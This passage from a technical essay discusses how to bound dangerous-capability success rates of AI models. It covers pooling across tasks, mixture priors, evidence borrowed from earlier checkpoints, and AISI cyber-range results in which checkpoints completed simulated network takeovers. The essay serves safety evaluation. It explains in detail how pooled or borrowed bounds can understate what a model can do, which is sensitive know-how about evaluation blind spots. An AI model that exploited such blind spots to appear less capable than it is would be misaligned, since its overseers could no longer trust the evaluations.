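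They also used the posteriors to choose the next prompt to run, picking the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a threshold. This cut the number of runs by more than 40% on two agent benchmarks. It gave no improvement on JailbreakBench at a 95% threshold because the prompts behaved too much alike. A dangerous-capability suite with no successes has the same problem, because no early result suggests which prompts should get extra attempts.

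### Right on average, wrong about one task

Statisticians distinguish two guarantees for a set of 95% intervals. Individual coverage means that each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its own true value. Average coverage means only that these chances average at least 95% across the set. With 20 tasks, intervals that always contain the true value for nineteen tasks and never for the twentieth have an average coverage of exactly 95%.

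Complete pooling does this in the hidden-task example. Suppose an evaluator applies the pooled bound whatever the results. The bound is always correct for the nineteen impossible tasks, but never for the exceptional one. Even if all ten attempts at the exceptional task succeeded, 10 successes in 200 would give an upper bound of 8.3%, still below the true 20%. Coverage therefore averages 95% across the twenty tasks but is zero for the exceptional task.

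Partial pooling has a milder form of the same weakness. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, studied the usual intervals for shrunken estimates, such as estimates of how much each US neighborhood affects children's later incomes. These intervals assume that the true values follow a normal distribution. When that assumption is wrong, nominal 95% intervals can contain as few as 74% of the true values on average.

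The worst case has the same pattern as a suite with exceptional tasks. When shrinkage is almost total, each interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations of the true values on either side of the group mean. If 74% of the true values are at the mean and the other 26% are just over 1.96 standard deviations away, the variance is still correct, because $0.26 \times 1.96^2 \approx 1$, but the intervals miss all of the outlying 26%.

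As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues find that average coverage falls short by less than five percentage points if at least 30% of the weight in each estimate is on its own data. With ten attempts per task, that means a prior strength of about 23 or less. A Beta(1, 99) prior leaves 9% of the weight on the task's own ten attempts, well below 30%. Their calculations are for normally distributed estimates, so the rule is only a rough guide for counts of successes.

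They also construct wider intervals that keep 95% average coverage whatever the distribution of true values. If that distribution is normal and each estimate keeps at least 10% of its own weight, the wider intervals are at most 11% longer than the usual ones. However, the method has to estimate the spread of the true values from the data, and its guarantee excludes the case of no spread, which is exactly what an all-zero suite looks like.

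Even these intervals guarantee coverage only on average across units. Armstrong and colleagues show that coverage falls below the nominal rate for units whose true values lie far from what the group predicts, and nobody can observe that distance directly. If a known characteristic might explain the distance, adding that characteristic to the model restores average coverage among units that share it. This is a reason to include each task's domain when modeling an AI suite. Doing so does not help when a task is exceptional for a reason nobody has recorded.

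Pooling cannot produce a worthwhile gain without some undercoverage. If a 95% interval must be valid for every unit separately, no method can make it more than 15% shorter on average than the interval without shrinkage. Suppose a named task is attempted ten times, and a rule reports a bound below 26% for it when every attempt in the suite fails. Consider a system whose success rate is between the reported bound and 26% on that task and zero on all others. The probability that all its attempts fail is more than 5%, and whenever they do, the bound is wrong. So after ten failures, 26% is the lowest bound that gives 95% confidence for a named task without any assumption about how it relates to the others.

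### Limiting how far an estimate can move

One remedy is to cap the shrinkage. In early work, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayes estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean, and they proposed compromises between it and the raw estimate. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), they tried one such compromise on the 18 batting records that Stan's tutorial also uses, predicting each player's average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 turns at bat.

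Ordinary shrinkage had less than a third of the raw averages' total squared error, but its estimate for Roberto Clemente, who was included because he was known to be exceptionally good, was poor. Clemente had hit .400 so far, shrinkage lowered that to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The compromise kept each estimate within 0.68 standard errors of the raw value, which put Clemente at .351. In theory, this cap lowers the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and keeps 80% of shrinkage's overall improvement.

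The cap makes estimates worse when a player's early record is misleading. Thurman Munson began with .178 and hit .316 afterward. His average was the worst predicted under every method, and the cap increased the error by holding his estimate close to the bad start. Efron and Morris report that limiting shrinkage therefore increased the worst error in this dataset, even though it reduces the worst expected error.

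For dangerous tasks, limiting how far pooling can move an estimate helps once there has been a success. With three successes in ten attempts, the same limit of 0.68 standard errors would keep the estimate at about 20% instead of letting it fall to 3.6%. When every attempt fails, the limit does not help, because there is no high estimate for pooling to pull down. An evaluator could limit the bounds instead, for example by never reporting a pooled bound below half the unpooled one. After ten failures, the reported bound would then be at least 13%. The choice of one half would be a policy decision that no data could justify.

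### Heavy tails

A hierarchical model can also allow for exceptional tasks by giving the shared distribution heavier tails, which make a few tasks far from the rest more probable under the model. In a logistic model, this usually means replacing the normal distribution of log-odds with a Student t distribution.

The table compares two choices for the shared distribution, a normal distribution and a fairly heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both have a median success rate of 1% and a scale of 1 on the log-odds.

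| Shared distribution | Mean after 3 successes in 10 | 95% bound after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 3.9% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 20% | 4.3% |

The t distribution's heavier tails more than double the estimate for a task with three successes, but raise the bound for a task with none by less than half a percentage point. Three successes are very unlikely unless the task's rate is well above 1%, and the t distribution lets the estimate rise much further than the normal distribution does. Ten failures are consistent with a rate near the center of either distribution, so they give no reason to treat the task as exceptional.

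### Letting a task leave the pool

A third remedy gives each task some probability of being unrelated to the others. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (2015) for small drug trials with several groups of patients. A group's response rate comes from the shared distribution with a stated prior probability. Otherwise, the rate has its own prior and borrows no information from the other groups. The data then update the probability that the group belongs in the pool.

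A simple version for dangerous tasks gives each task's success rate a 50% chance of following Beta(1, 99) and a 50% chance of following a uniform prior. It treats the Beta(1, 99) pool as already fixed by earlier results. The calculation after three successes in ten attempts is as follows.

1. The pooled prior gives this result a probability of 0.053%, and the uniform prior gives it 9.1%.
2. The two started with equal weight, so the posterior probability that the task is outside the pool is $9.1/(9.1+0.053)$, or 99.4%.
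3. The estimated success rate is almost exactly the one from the uniform prior alone, 33%, compared with 3.6% under full pooling.

If all ten attempts at the task fail instead, the pooled prior gives that result a probability of 91%, and the uniform prior again gives 9.1%. The probability that the task belongs in the pool therefore rises from 50% to 91%. The upper bound is 5.6%, above the 2.7% from the pool alone but far below the 24% from the uniform prior. If the task's true success rate is 20% and all ten attempts failed by chance, those failures still count as evidence that the task is like the others.

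The bound now depends heavily on the prior probability of belonging to the pool. Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, describe a useful way of examining such a choice, which they call a tipping-point analysis. Their method finds the smallest weight on the borrowed evidence that would still support the conclusion. In the present example, ten failures support these bounds:

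| Bound the evaluator wants to claim | Prior probability needed that the task belongs in the pool |
|---|---|
| 3% | 83% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 7% |

To claim 3%, the evaluator must have been at least 83% sure before the test that this task was like the rest. People who know the tasks can discuss whether that confidence is justified. It may be reasonable for a task in the same domain, with the same tools and similar steps, but it would be hard to defend for the only task in the suite that requires, say, reverse-engineering compiled software.

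Neuenschwander and colleagues found in two case studies, one with three groups and one with four, that the mixture borrowed less for extreme groups and produced fewer false positives than ordinary pooling. They acknowledge that it requires more careful priors and a good understanding of the context. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, add that people commonly set the probability of belonging to the pool at 50% because they have no better value, and that the data then change it too little to keep dissimilar groups apart. They propose setting it from the similarity of the observed results. If every task in a suite shows ten failures, the results are identical, and that method would put every task in the pool.

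### What cancer trials found

Medical researchers have studied the hidden-task problem for longer than AI evaluators have, in trials that give one drug to patients with several types of cancer. The drug's effect often differs between cancer types, even though the tumors share the genetic change it targets, which makes a similar effect plausible. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* cites the MyPathway study, in which response to a pair of drugs differed greatly between tumor types with the same altered gene.

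Each cancer type corresponds to a task and each patient to an attempt, so a single cancer type that responds to the drug corresponds to a single dangerous task that the system can do. Declaring a useless drug effective is a serious mistake in medicine, but the equivalent mistake in an inability argument, setting the bound too high, mostly leads to more testing. The figures that matter most for AI are therefore those for missing the only cancer type that responds.

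In *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, Freidlin and Korn (2013) simulated trials with hierarchical models and concluded that the models did not work well because the outcomes contained too little information to show whether borrowing was appropriate. They thought simple pooling might still be useful when there was strong reason to expect similar activity in every group.

Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed the problem with 5,000 simulated trials per scenario. Each trial had four groups of up to 30 patients. A response rate of 20% meant the drug was not worth pursuing, and 35% meant it was promising. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly approved the drug 10% of the time in each group when all four rates were 20%. The last column shows their own alternative.

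| True response rates | Outcome measured | Separate analysis | Hierarchical | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four groups | Detecting each effect | 72% | 97% | 80% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | Detecting the one effect | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 35% in one, 15% in three | Detecting the one effect | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| 20% in one, 45% in three | Wrongly approving the drug for the one | 10% | 55% | 12% |

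The hierarchical model helped greatly when all four groups responded but did harm when one differed from the rest. The weaker the other three groups, the more often it missed the only responsive one. The posterior for the variation between groups was nearly the same whether all four responded or only two did, so the model borrowed strongly in both cases. Adding patients would not have solved this, because the number of groups limits how well a model can estimate the variation between them.

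Chu and Yuan therefore set the degree of pooling with a formula fixed before the trial, instead of estimating the variation in the usual way. The formula uses a standard measure of how much the observed response rates differ. They choose the formula by simulation so that pooling is strong when all groups respond and almost absent when some do not. As the table shows, this recovers most of the power to find a lone effect but loses most of the benefit of pooling. The method would also fail on an all-zero suite, because the measure of difference approaches zero as the groups' results converge, and the formula then produces complete pooling.

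### The case for borrowing

Defenders of hierarchical models accept that these models make a single effective group harder to detect, but argue that the gains elsewhere are worth it. Berry, Broglio and colleagues also simulated four groups in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (2013). With borrowing, the chance of detecting an effect was at least 98% in every group when the drug worked in all of them, but 65% when it worked in only one. They still consider the hierarchical design strong because it reached the correct conclusion more often than the alternatives in many scenarios.

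Later comparisons support them on that point. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* finds that Bayesian borrowing had substantial advantages over separate analysis in nearly all the simulated groups in five of its scenarios. *Design and analysis of umbrella trials* notes that hierarchical methods have outperformed complete pooling in many settings, but warns that working out the details of borrowing may take extensive preliminary work.

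Daniells and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They simulated 20,000 trials, each with five groups of 13 patients, and drew new true response rates for every trial instead of fixing a few scenarios. Each group's true rate was equally likely to fall between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%.

| Method | Effects detected | False positives | All five groups judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
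| Separate analysis | 81% | 2.3% | 58% |
| Hierarchical | 88% | 5.0% | 63% |
| Mixture that lets groups leave the pool | 86% | 3.2% | 64% |

The mixture kept most of the gain in detection with a smaller rise in false positives, which makes it the best of the three for a drug developer who expects varied results. But these averages include few cases in which exactly one group responds. When each of five groups has an even chance of responding, this happens in only 16% of trials. For a system that has failed nearly everything, the main possibility the evaluator has to rule out is that one task is achievable among many impossible ones. In that scenario, simulations from both sides show that full borrowing can make detection harder.

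Estimating variation is also harder in the AI case when a suite has no successes on any task. The simulated trials nearly always contained some successes, because even patients in the unresponsive groups sometimes responded.

### Checks to run before relying on a pooled bound

The simplest check is to list the pooled and unpooled bounds side by side for every task, along with its successes and attempts. In the running example, each task's row would show 0 successes in 10 attempts, an unpooled bound of 26% and a pooled bound of 1.5%. Readers can then see that nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming the tasks are alike. If the safety argument works with the 26% bound, that assumption doesn't need to be defended.

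Leaving out one task at a time measures the same dependence more precisely. The evaluator fits the model to nineteen tasks and predicts the results on the twentieth. With complete pooling and no successes, the 190 failures on the nineteen tasks give an upper bound of 1.6% for the twentieth. Adding that task's own ten failures lowers the bound only to 1.5%, so the bound depends almost entirely on results from the other tasks.

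The same procedure can expose an exceptional task if the model has succeeded on it. Under a pool described by Beta(1, 99), the probability of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 0.06% for a single task, and the probability that at least one of 20 tasks produces such a result is about 1%. If a task does produce one, the evaluator should weaken the pooling or remove that task from the pool. When all ten attempts fail on every task, each left-out result agrees well with the prediction, so passing this check is no evidence against an exceptional task on which the model has yet to succeed.

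An evaluator can check whether pooling hides an exceptional task by planting one in simulated data. The evaluator simulates results in which one task has a known success rate and the rest are impossible, runs the entire analysis on them, and counts how often the reported upper bound for the planted task falls below that rate. The table shows the results for four of the methods above, with ten attempts per task.

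| Method | Bound too low for a planted 10% task | Bound too low for a planted 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound without pooling | 0% | 0% |
| Half Beta(1, 99), half uniform | 35% | 11% |
| Beta(1, 49) for every task | 74% | 99.9% |
| Complete pooling | 100% | 100% |

The mixture's bound falls below the true rate only when the model never succeeds at the planted task, because one success raises the bound above that rate. The Beta(1, 49) prior fails much more often because it carries as much weight as 50 attempts. If the true rate is 20%, the model must succeed in at least seven of ten attempts to raise the bound above it. Evaluators should run this test with their own statistical model and several planted rates before the real evaluation, while they can still change the model or add attempts. Increasing the attempts per task from 10 to 29 would lower the chance of seeing no successes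 on a task with a 10% success rate from 35% to below 5%.

The last safeguard is to decide which tasks belong together before seeing any results. Suppose the system succeeds in three of ten attempts at one task and fails every attempt at the other nineteen. If the evaluator then decides that the first task was of a different kind and excludes it, the 190 failures give a pooled bound of 1.6% for the other nineteen tasks, whereas keeping all 200 attempts gives 3.8%. The exclusion may be justified, but an evaluator who can always find a reason to remove a task with successes will get a reassuring bound whatever the system can do. Chu and Yuan similarly fix their pooling formula in the trial protocol so that no one can choose the degree of borrowing to favor a particular result.

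For a dangerous-capability suite, the written plan should list the groups, explain why the tasks in each are alike, and state what will happen to a group if the model succeeds at one of its tasks. Smaller groups make the bounds less precise. Splitting the running example into two domains of ten tasks raises the completely pooled bound from 1.5% to 3.0% in each, but failures in one domain no longer lower the bound on tasks in the other.

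## Borrowing evidence from earlier checkpoints and related models

When evaluators test a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one point in its training), earlier checkpoints and other developers' models have often already attempted the same tasks. Evaluators can use those systems' failures as evidence without running more tests, but the strength of that evidence depends mainly on whether the systems that failed were stronger or weaker than the new checkpoint.

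### Failures carry over in one direction

Suppose an older system has failed a task 40 times and a new system has failed it 10 times. The probability of all 50 failures is

$$(1-p_{\text{old}})^{40}\,(1-p_{\text{new}})^{10}.$$

If the old system is at least as good at the task, then $p_{\text{old}} \ge p_{\text{new}}$ and this product is at most $(1-p_{\text{new}})^{50}$. All 50 failures then count, and the exact 95% bound for the new system is 5.8%. If the new system may be better, $p_{\text{old}}$ could be zero, which would make the first factor 1, so only the new system's own ten failures count. The bound is then 26%, however many times the old system failed.

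Developers normally build a successor to be better than the earlier model, so the earlier model's test failures usually don't help set an upper bound on the successor's capability. Such failures are helpful when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper version of the model that failed.

Even then, the evaluator needs evidence that the system with the stronger reputation is stronger at this task. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 includes a test built from 20 research problems that had each delayed the company by at least a day. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared, at 5.8%, but with so few problems and such low scores, its lead could easily be chance. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 13 models given 84 game-programming tasks with 16 attempts at each. Google's Gemini models did not improve overall from one generation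 to the next, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 at writing scripts but eighth at changing game scenes.

A strong model may also fail because its training makes it refuse. Those failures are not evidence about what a weaker model that doesn't refuse can do. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals.

### Counting old attempts at a fraction

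The simplest compromise between full credit and none is the power prior, which medical statisticians use to bring patients from an earlier trial into a new one. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $w$ between 0 and 1. For $m$ old failures and a uniform starting prior, this gives

$$(1-p)^{wm} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{Beta}(1,\;1+wm),$$

so each old failure counts as a fraction $w$ of a new one. After $n$ new failures, the 95% bound is $1-0.05^{1/(1+wm+n)}$. The table uses 40 old failures.

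| Weight on old failures | Bound before any new attempts | Bound after 10 new failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 9% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% |

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the difficulty of choosing the weight as the main criticism of the method. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, because the analyst has to choose the weight before seeing any new results.

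When the old checkpoint failed every attempt, the weight corresponds to an assumption about how much the success rate has risen. Suppose the new checkpoint's success rate, $p$, is $k$ times the old one's. The probability of the $m$ old failures is then $(1-p/k)^m$, which for small $p$ is close to $(1-p)^{m/k}$, the factor they contribute under a power prior with weight $1/k$. A weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a doubled success rate, and a weight of 0.1 to a tenfold rise. An evaluator can more easily argue about whether a month of further training could double a success rate than about an abstract discount.

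The translation also shows that no weight above zero can represent a checkpoint that has acquired a skill its predecessor lacked entirely, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### Letting the data choose the discount

Several methods try to learn the discount by comparing old and new results. The modified power prior treats $w$ as unknown and gives it a prior of its own. With $m$ old failures, $n$ new failures and a uniform starting prior on the success rate, the formula in Bennett and colleagues' paper reduces to

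$$P(n \text{ new failures} \mid w) = \frac{1+wm}{1+wm+n}.$$

This probability always increases with $w$, so new failures can only be evidence for more borrowing. In the example, ten new failures have a probability of 9% at zero weight and 80% at full weight. Most of that difference comes from the uniform prior that remains at zero weight, under which the system's expected success rate is 50%.

With a uniform prior on $w$, the ten failures raise its mean from 0.50 to 0.58. The bound then depends on how the analyst uses the posterior for $w$. Averaging over all values of $w$ gives 10%. Fixing $w$ at its posterior mean, as Bennett and colleagues do in some of their analyses, gives 8.4%. Fixing $w$ at its most probable value, which they also consider, means full weight ($w = 1$) and gives 5.7%.

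If the new checkpoint succeeded three times in ten instead, the mean weight would fall to 0.24. The method can detect that borrowing was a mistake only after the system has completed the dangerous task.

Commensurate priors let the old and new success rates differ. The new log-odds follow a normal distribution centered on the old log-odds, with a precision $\tau$ (one over the variance) that the model estimates. Bennett and colleagues use two priors for $\tau$ from the original proposal. In the convention of WinBUGS, a program they mention for fitting such models, these priors put the typical difference between old and new at around 0.1 or 0.3 in log-odds, and give only a 1% or 5% probability to a standard deviation above 1. Such priors may suit two groups of patients on the same treatment, but using them for successive checkpoints comes close to assuming that nothing has changed.

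The same specification gives the old log-odds a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. As with single tasks, such a wide prior lowers the bound when there are no successes. If the old and new rates are identical, the upper bound after 40 failures is about 1.5% under this prior, compared with 7% under a uniform prior.

Meta-analytic priors extend the idea to several earlier data sets by treating each as a draw from a shared distribution and predicting the next draw. This is the hierarchical model with checkpoints in place of tasks. Its weakness here is that it treats the checkpoints as exchangeable. The newest checkpoint is given equal chances of falling above or below the average of its predecessors, even though the evaluator knows their order and expects later ones to be better. A robust version adds some probability that the new data are unrelated to the old, like the mixtures that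 allow for a task that doesn't belong in the pool.

### A random walk with upward drift

A random walk uses the order. Each checkpoint's log-odds equal the previous checkpoint's plus a change with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + d + \sigma z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \text{Normal}(0,1).$$

A commensurate prior is one step of this walk with $d=0$. Over $K$ steps, the expected rise is $Kd$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, so older checkpoints provide weaker evidence. For instance, four steps with $d=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$ give an expected rise of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

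The next table starts from a uniform prior and 40 failures by the old checkpoint, and uses a total standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| Expected rise in log-odds | Bound before any new attempts | Bound after 10 new failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 (odds multiplied by 2.7) | 30% | 11% |
| 2 (odds multiplied by 7.4) | 54% | 16% |

Even if we expect no improvement, allowing for change between checkpoints doubles the untested checkpoint's upper bound from 7% to 14%. If we expect a rise of 2, the earlier checkpoint's failures no longer rule out a 50% chance of success.

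The last column is less cautious than it looks. Ten new failures lower the bound sharply because the statistical model treats them partly as evidence that the old success rate was tiny, or that the expected improvement did not happen. Both inferences assume that changes are normally distributed. An AI model that occasionally gains a whole skill at once would violate this assumption, and we could not detect the violation from the failures.

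Evaluators should expect larger changes between checkpoints on tasks with many steps than on short exercises. If a system must complete all 32 steps of a task, a 90% success rate on each step gives an overall rate of 3.4%, assuming the steps are independent. A modest improvement to 95% per step raises the overall rate to 19%, an increase of 1.9 in log-odds.

### Two cyber ranges in 2026

AISI tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Neither has active defenders.

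The cyber range The Last Ones provides a well-documented test of borrowing evidence from related models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, six earlier models made 40 attempts in total, five or ten per model, with a budget of 100 million tokens, and none completed the range. An early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

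Those 40 failures match the worked example. At full weight, they give an upper bound of 7% on an untested model's success rate and a 0.6% probability of three or more successes in its first ten attempts. At half weight, that probability is 2.7%. To keep it above 5%, the evaluator would have had to weight the old failures at about 0.36 or less, which is equivalent to assuming that the success rate had nearly tripled.

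AISI had also stopped 55 runs by earlier models at 10 million tokens. Pooling all 95 failures would have lowered the bound to 3.1% and made the result about ten times more surprising. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets than older ones do. An older model's failure at a small budget is therefore particularly weak evidence about what a newer model can do with a large one, which is a reason to leave such runs out. The researchers recommend comparing model generations at the same token budgets, over a wide range of budgets.

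Results on Cooling Tower test whether evidence can be borrowed between checkpoints of a single model. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI notes that capability can jump between versions of one model, without a new release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the record of all other models on Cooling Tower as 0 in 10.

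AISI's first report does not state how many attempts the early checkpoint made at Cooling Tower. If it made ten, as it did at The Last Ones, the failures support these statements about the later checkpoint:

| Failures counted | 95% credible bound | Probability of 3 or more successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The early checkpoint's 10, at full weight | 24% | 9% |
| The early checkpoint's 10 and 30 by three other models, at full weight | 7% | 0.6% |
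| The same 40 at half weight | 13% | 2.7% |

The later checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% lower limit of 8.7% on its success rate, so the pooled upper bound of 7% was almost certainly too low. The upper bound of 24% from the early checkpoint alone may have been correct.

Cooling Tower alone provides little evidence that the model's ability jumped. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from the later checkpoint 11% of the time. When The Last Ones is included, an exact test gives about a 3% chance of so large a difference, so the later checkpoint probably was better. If it wasn't, the early checkpoint's success rate was probably around 15%, and the pooled bound was too low for that checkpoint as well.

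These two cases attract attention because the newer system succeeded. In many other cases, the older system's failures would have correctly predicted the newer system's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for example, failed all 20 of their attempts at The Last Ones, as their predecessors had. Estimating a sensible weight for earlier results requires a record of every pair of successive checkpoints, including those where nothing changed. Still, the results on the two ranges show that giving earlier failures full weight can lead to badly wrong predictions, even between versions of one model tested by the same institute.

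### Models from the same developer

Borrowing across models also requires deciding which models count as related. Turkel and colleagues fitted a statistical model with an ability for each of 13 AI models, grouped into families by their four providers. They found that 79% of the variance in ability lay between families (95% interval 71% to 87%), and the rest between versions from the same provider. The grouping did not create this result, since the share was still 76% when they removed the family level from the statistical model. Shuffling the family labels at random reduced it to 25%.

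This supports giving more weight to results from the same developer, for example by adding a family effect to the logistic model. The evidence is limited to four providers, one kind of work and models of similar age. Over a longer period, improvement within each family would account for more of the variance.

It also concerns overall ability, which can hide large differences on individual tasks. The five best models all had average success rates of about 51%. If a task counts as solved when a model passes more than half its attempts, 27 tasks were solved by all five models and 58 by at least one. Those numbers would have been about 37 and 47 if the models had differed only by chance. A typical pair of the five differed clearly on 17 tasks, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference.

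Hardy and colleagues had found almost no variation of this kind, but many of their task-model pairs had only one run. Turkel and colleagues had 16 runs for every pair, so they could measure such differences more reliably. Their result is a reason to heavily discount failures by another developer's model on a specific dangerous task, even if the two models have the same average score.

All 13 models failed six of the tasks on all 16 attempts, although human-written solutions pass the same checks. With complete pooling, the 208 failures on each task give an upper bound of 1.4% on the success rate, compared with 17% from one model's 16 failures. Neither bound applies to the next model, and Turkel and colleagues warn against interpreting the fitted difficulty of these tasks, which depends on the prior.

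### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Reliability engineers have a similar problem when a component has never failed in testing. Atwood and Vaurio report that borrowing data from similar equipment often gives more accurate estimates than a noninformative prior. Hardware of the same design is well suited to borrowing because the parts are nearly identical. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues caution that similarity is much harder to demonstrate for software.

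They study a system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, whose owner replaces it with a version thought to be better. The assessor has two pieces of knowledge: a bound $u$ on the old system's failure rate, with doubt $\alpha$ that the bound is correct, and a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse than the old one. The new rate can exceed $u$ only if the old bound is wrong or the new system is worse. These have probabilities $\alpha$ and $1-c$, so

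$$P(p_{\text{new}} \le u) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-(1-c) \;=\; c-\alpha.$$

If $c$ is no greater than $\alpha$, we can conclude nothing about the new system. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could still be as high as 11%.

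For dangerous capabilities, the event to bound is a success, so "no worse" becomes "no more capable of this task". The inequality works well for a smaller version of a tested model. If 40 failures by the larger model imply that its success rate is below 8.6% with 97.5% probability, and the evaluator is 97.5% sure that the smaller model is no more capable of the task, then the smaller model's success rate is also below 8.6% with at least 95% probability.

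The parallel with safety systems works against an evaluator of a successor model, because improving a safety system lowers the rate that engineers want to bound, while improving an AI model raises the rate that the evaluator wants to bound. If the evaluator has a 95% bound for the old checkpoint but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the new one is no more capable, the probability that the bound holds for the new checkpoint is only guaranteed to be at least 15%.

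Littlewood and colleagues also show that a seemingly cautious shortcut is unsafe. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's posterior as the new system's prior and update it with new tests. In one of their examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, this shortcut gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000, but the assessor's beliefs are consistent with an expected rate as high as 2.6 in 100,000.

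The shortcut fails because it ignores how the two rates might be related. The new system might be no better than the old one when the old one is very reliable, but somewhat better when the old one is poor. Clean tests are then weak evidence against the poor cases, because the new system is just good enough to pass. The exact bound of 5.8% from all 50 failures still holds when the old system is known to be at least as capable. That bound limits how often the evaluator's procedure is wrong, while the result of Littlewood and colleagues concerns what the evaluator should believe after one particular set of tests.

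Old evidence can also stop applying when a product stays the same but its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding for it. Evidence about an AI model can likewise stop applying when the unchanged model is given a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

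In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of earlier similar systems to support a probability that new software will never fail. An AI evaluator might likewise use the track record of earlier models to justify concentrating prior probability near a success rate of zero. That record would need to include how later models did on tasks that earlier ones failed, since a task beyond one generation may be within reach of the next.

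### When a new checkpoint needs fresh tests

The power prior's weight can be turned into a rule. Suppose a safety argument needs a 95% bound of $U$, and the success rate may have risen by a factor of up to $k$ since the old checkpoint failed $m$ times. With a uniform starting prior and weight $1/k$, the number $n$ of fresh failures must satisfy

$$1 + \frac{m}{k} + n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-U)}.$$

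If the inequality holds with $n=0$, the old failures are enough. Otherwise, the evaluator also needs new attempts. The table gives the number of new failures needed per task when the old checkpoint failed 40 times.

| Bound needed | Old failures ignored | Rate may have risen tenfold | Rate may have quadrupled | Rate may have doubled | Rate has not risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
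| 10% | 28 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 5% | 58 | 54 | 48 | 38 | 18 |
| 1% | 298 | 294 | 288 | 278 | 258 |

Borrowing saves at most $m/k$ new attempts. When a loose bound is enough, few new attempts are needed, so there is little reason to depend on an assumption about $k$. A tight bound requires so many attempts that 40 old failures barely help. Borrowing is most useful for bounds between these extremes, if each attempt is expensive and the evaluator has good evidence that little has changed, such as a short interval of training and similar scores on easier tasks that both checkpoints sometimes complete.

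The rule does not apply if the new checkpoint could have gained a skill that the earlier one lacked, since no finite factor $k$ covers a rise from zero. It also assumes the same test setup, so a new scaffold, a larger token budget or fewer refusals requires new tests even if the model is unchanged.

Partial progress can show where a jump is most likely. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps but never finished. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 and finished three times. A record of "0 of 10" is the same whether the model reached the halfway point or failed at the first step. If the old checkpoint was getting close to finishing a task, the evaluator should give its failures on that task little or no weight and test that task again first.

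## Setting a prior from a capability trend

Older models' failures are weak evidence about a stronger successor, but the rate at which models have been improving is still informative. An evaluator can extrapolate that trend to predict the new model's general ability, convert the prediction into a success rate on the dangerous task, and use the result as a prior. The prior is usually weak, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. In the worked example below, it carries less weight than three attempts at the task would. It is most useful as a guard against assuming a very low success rate when models are improving fast.

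### Time horizons and capability indices

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's data cover 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks. METR paid engineers to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, but had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about 4 minutes.

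The simplest statistical model makes the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as task length doubles. If $H$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the task's length,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t),$$

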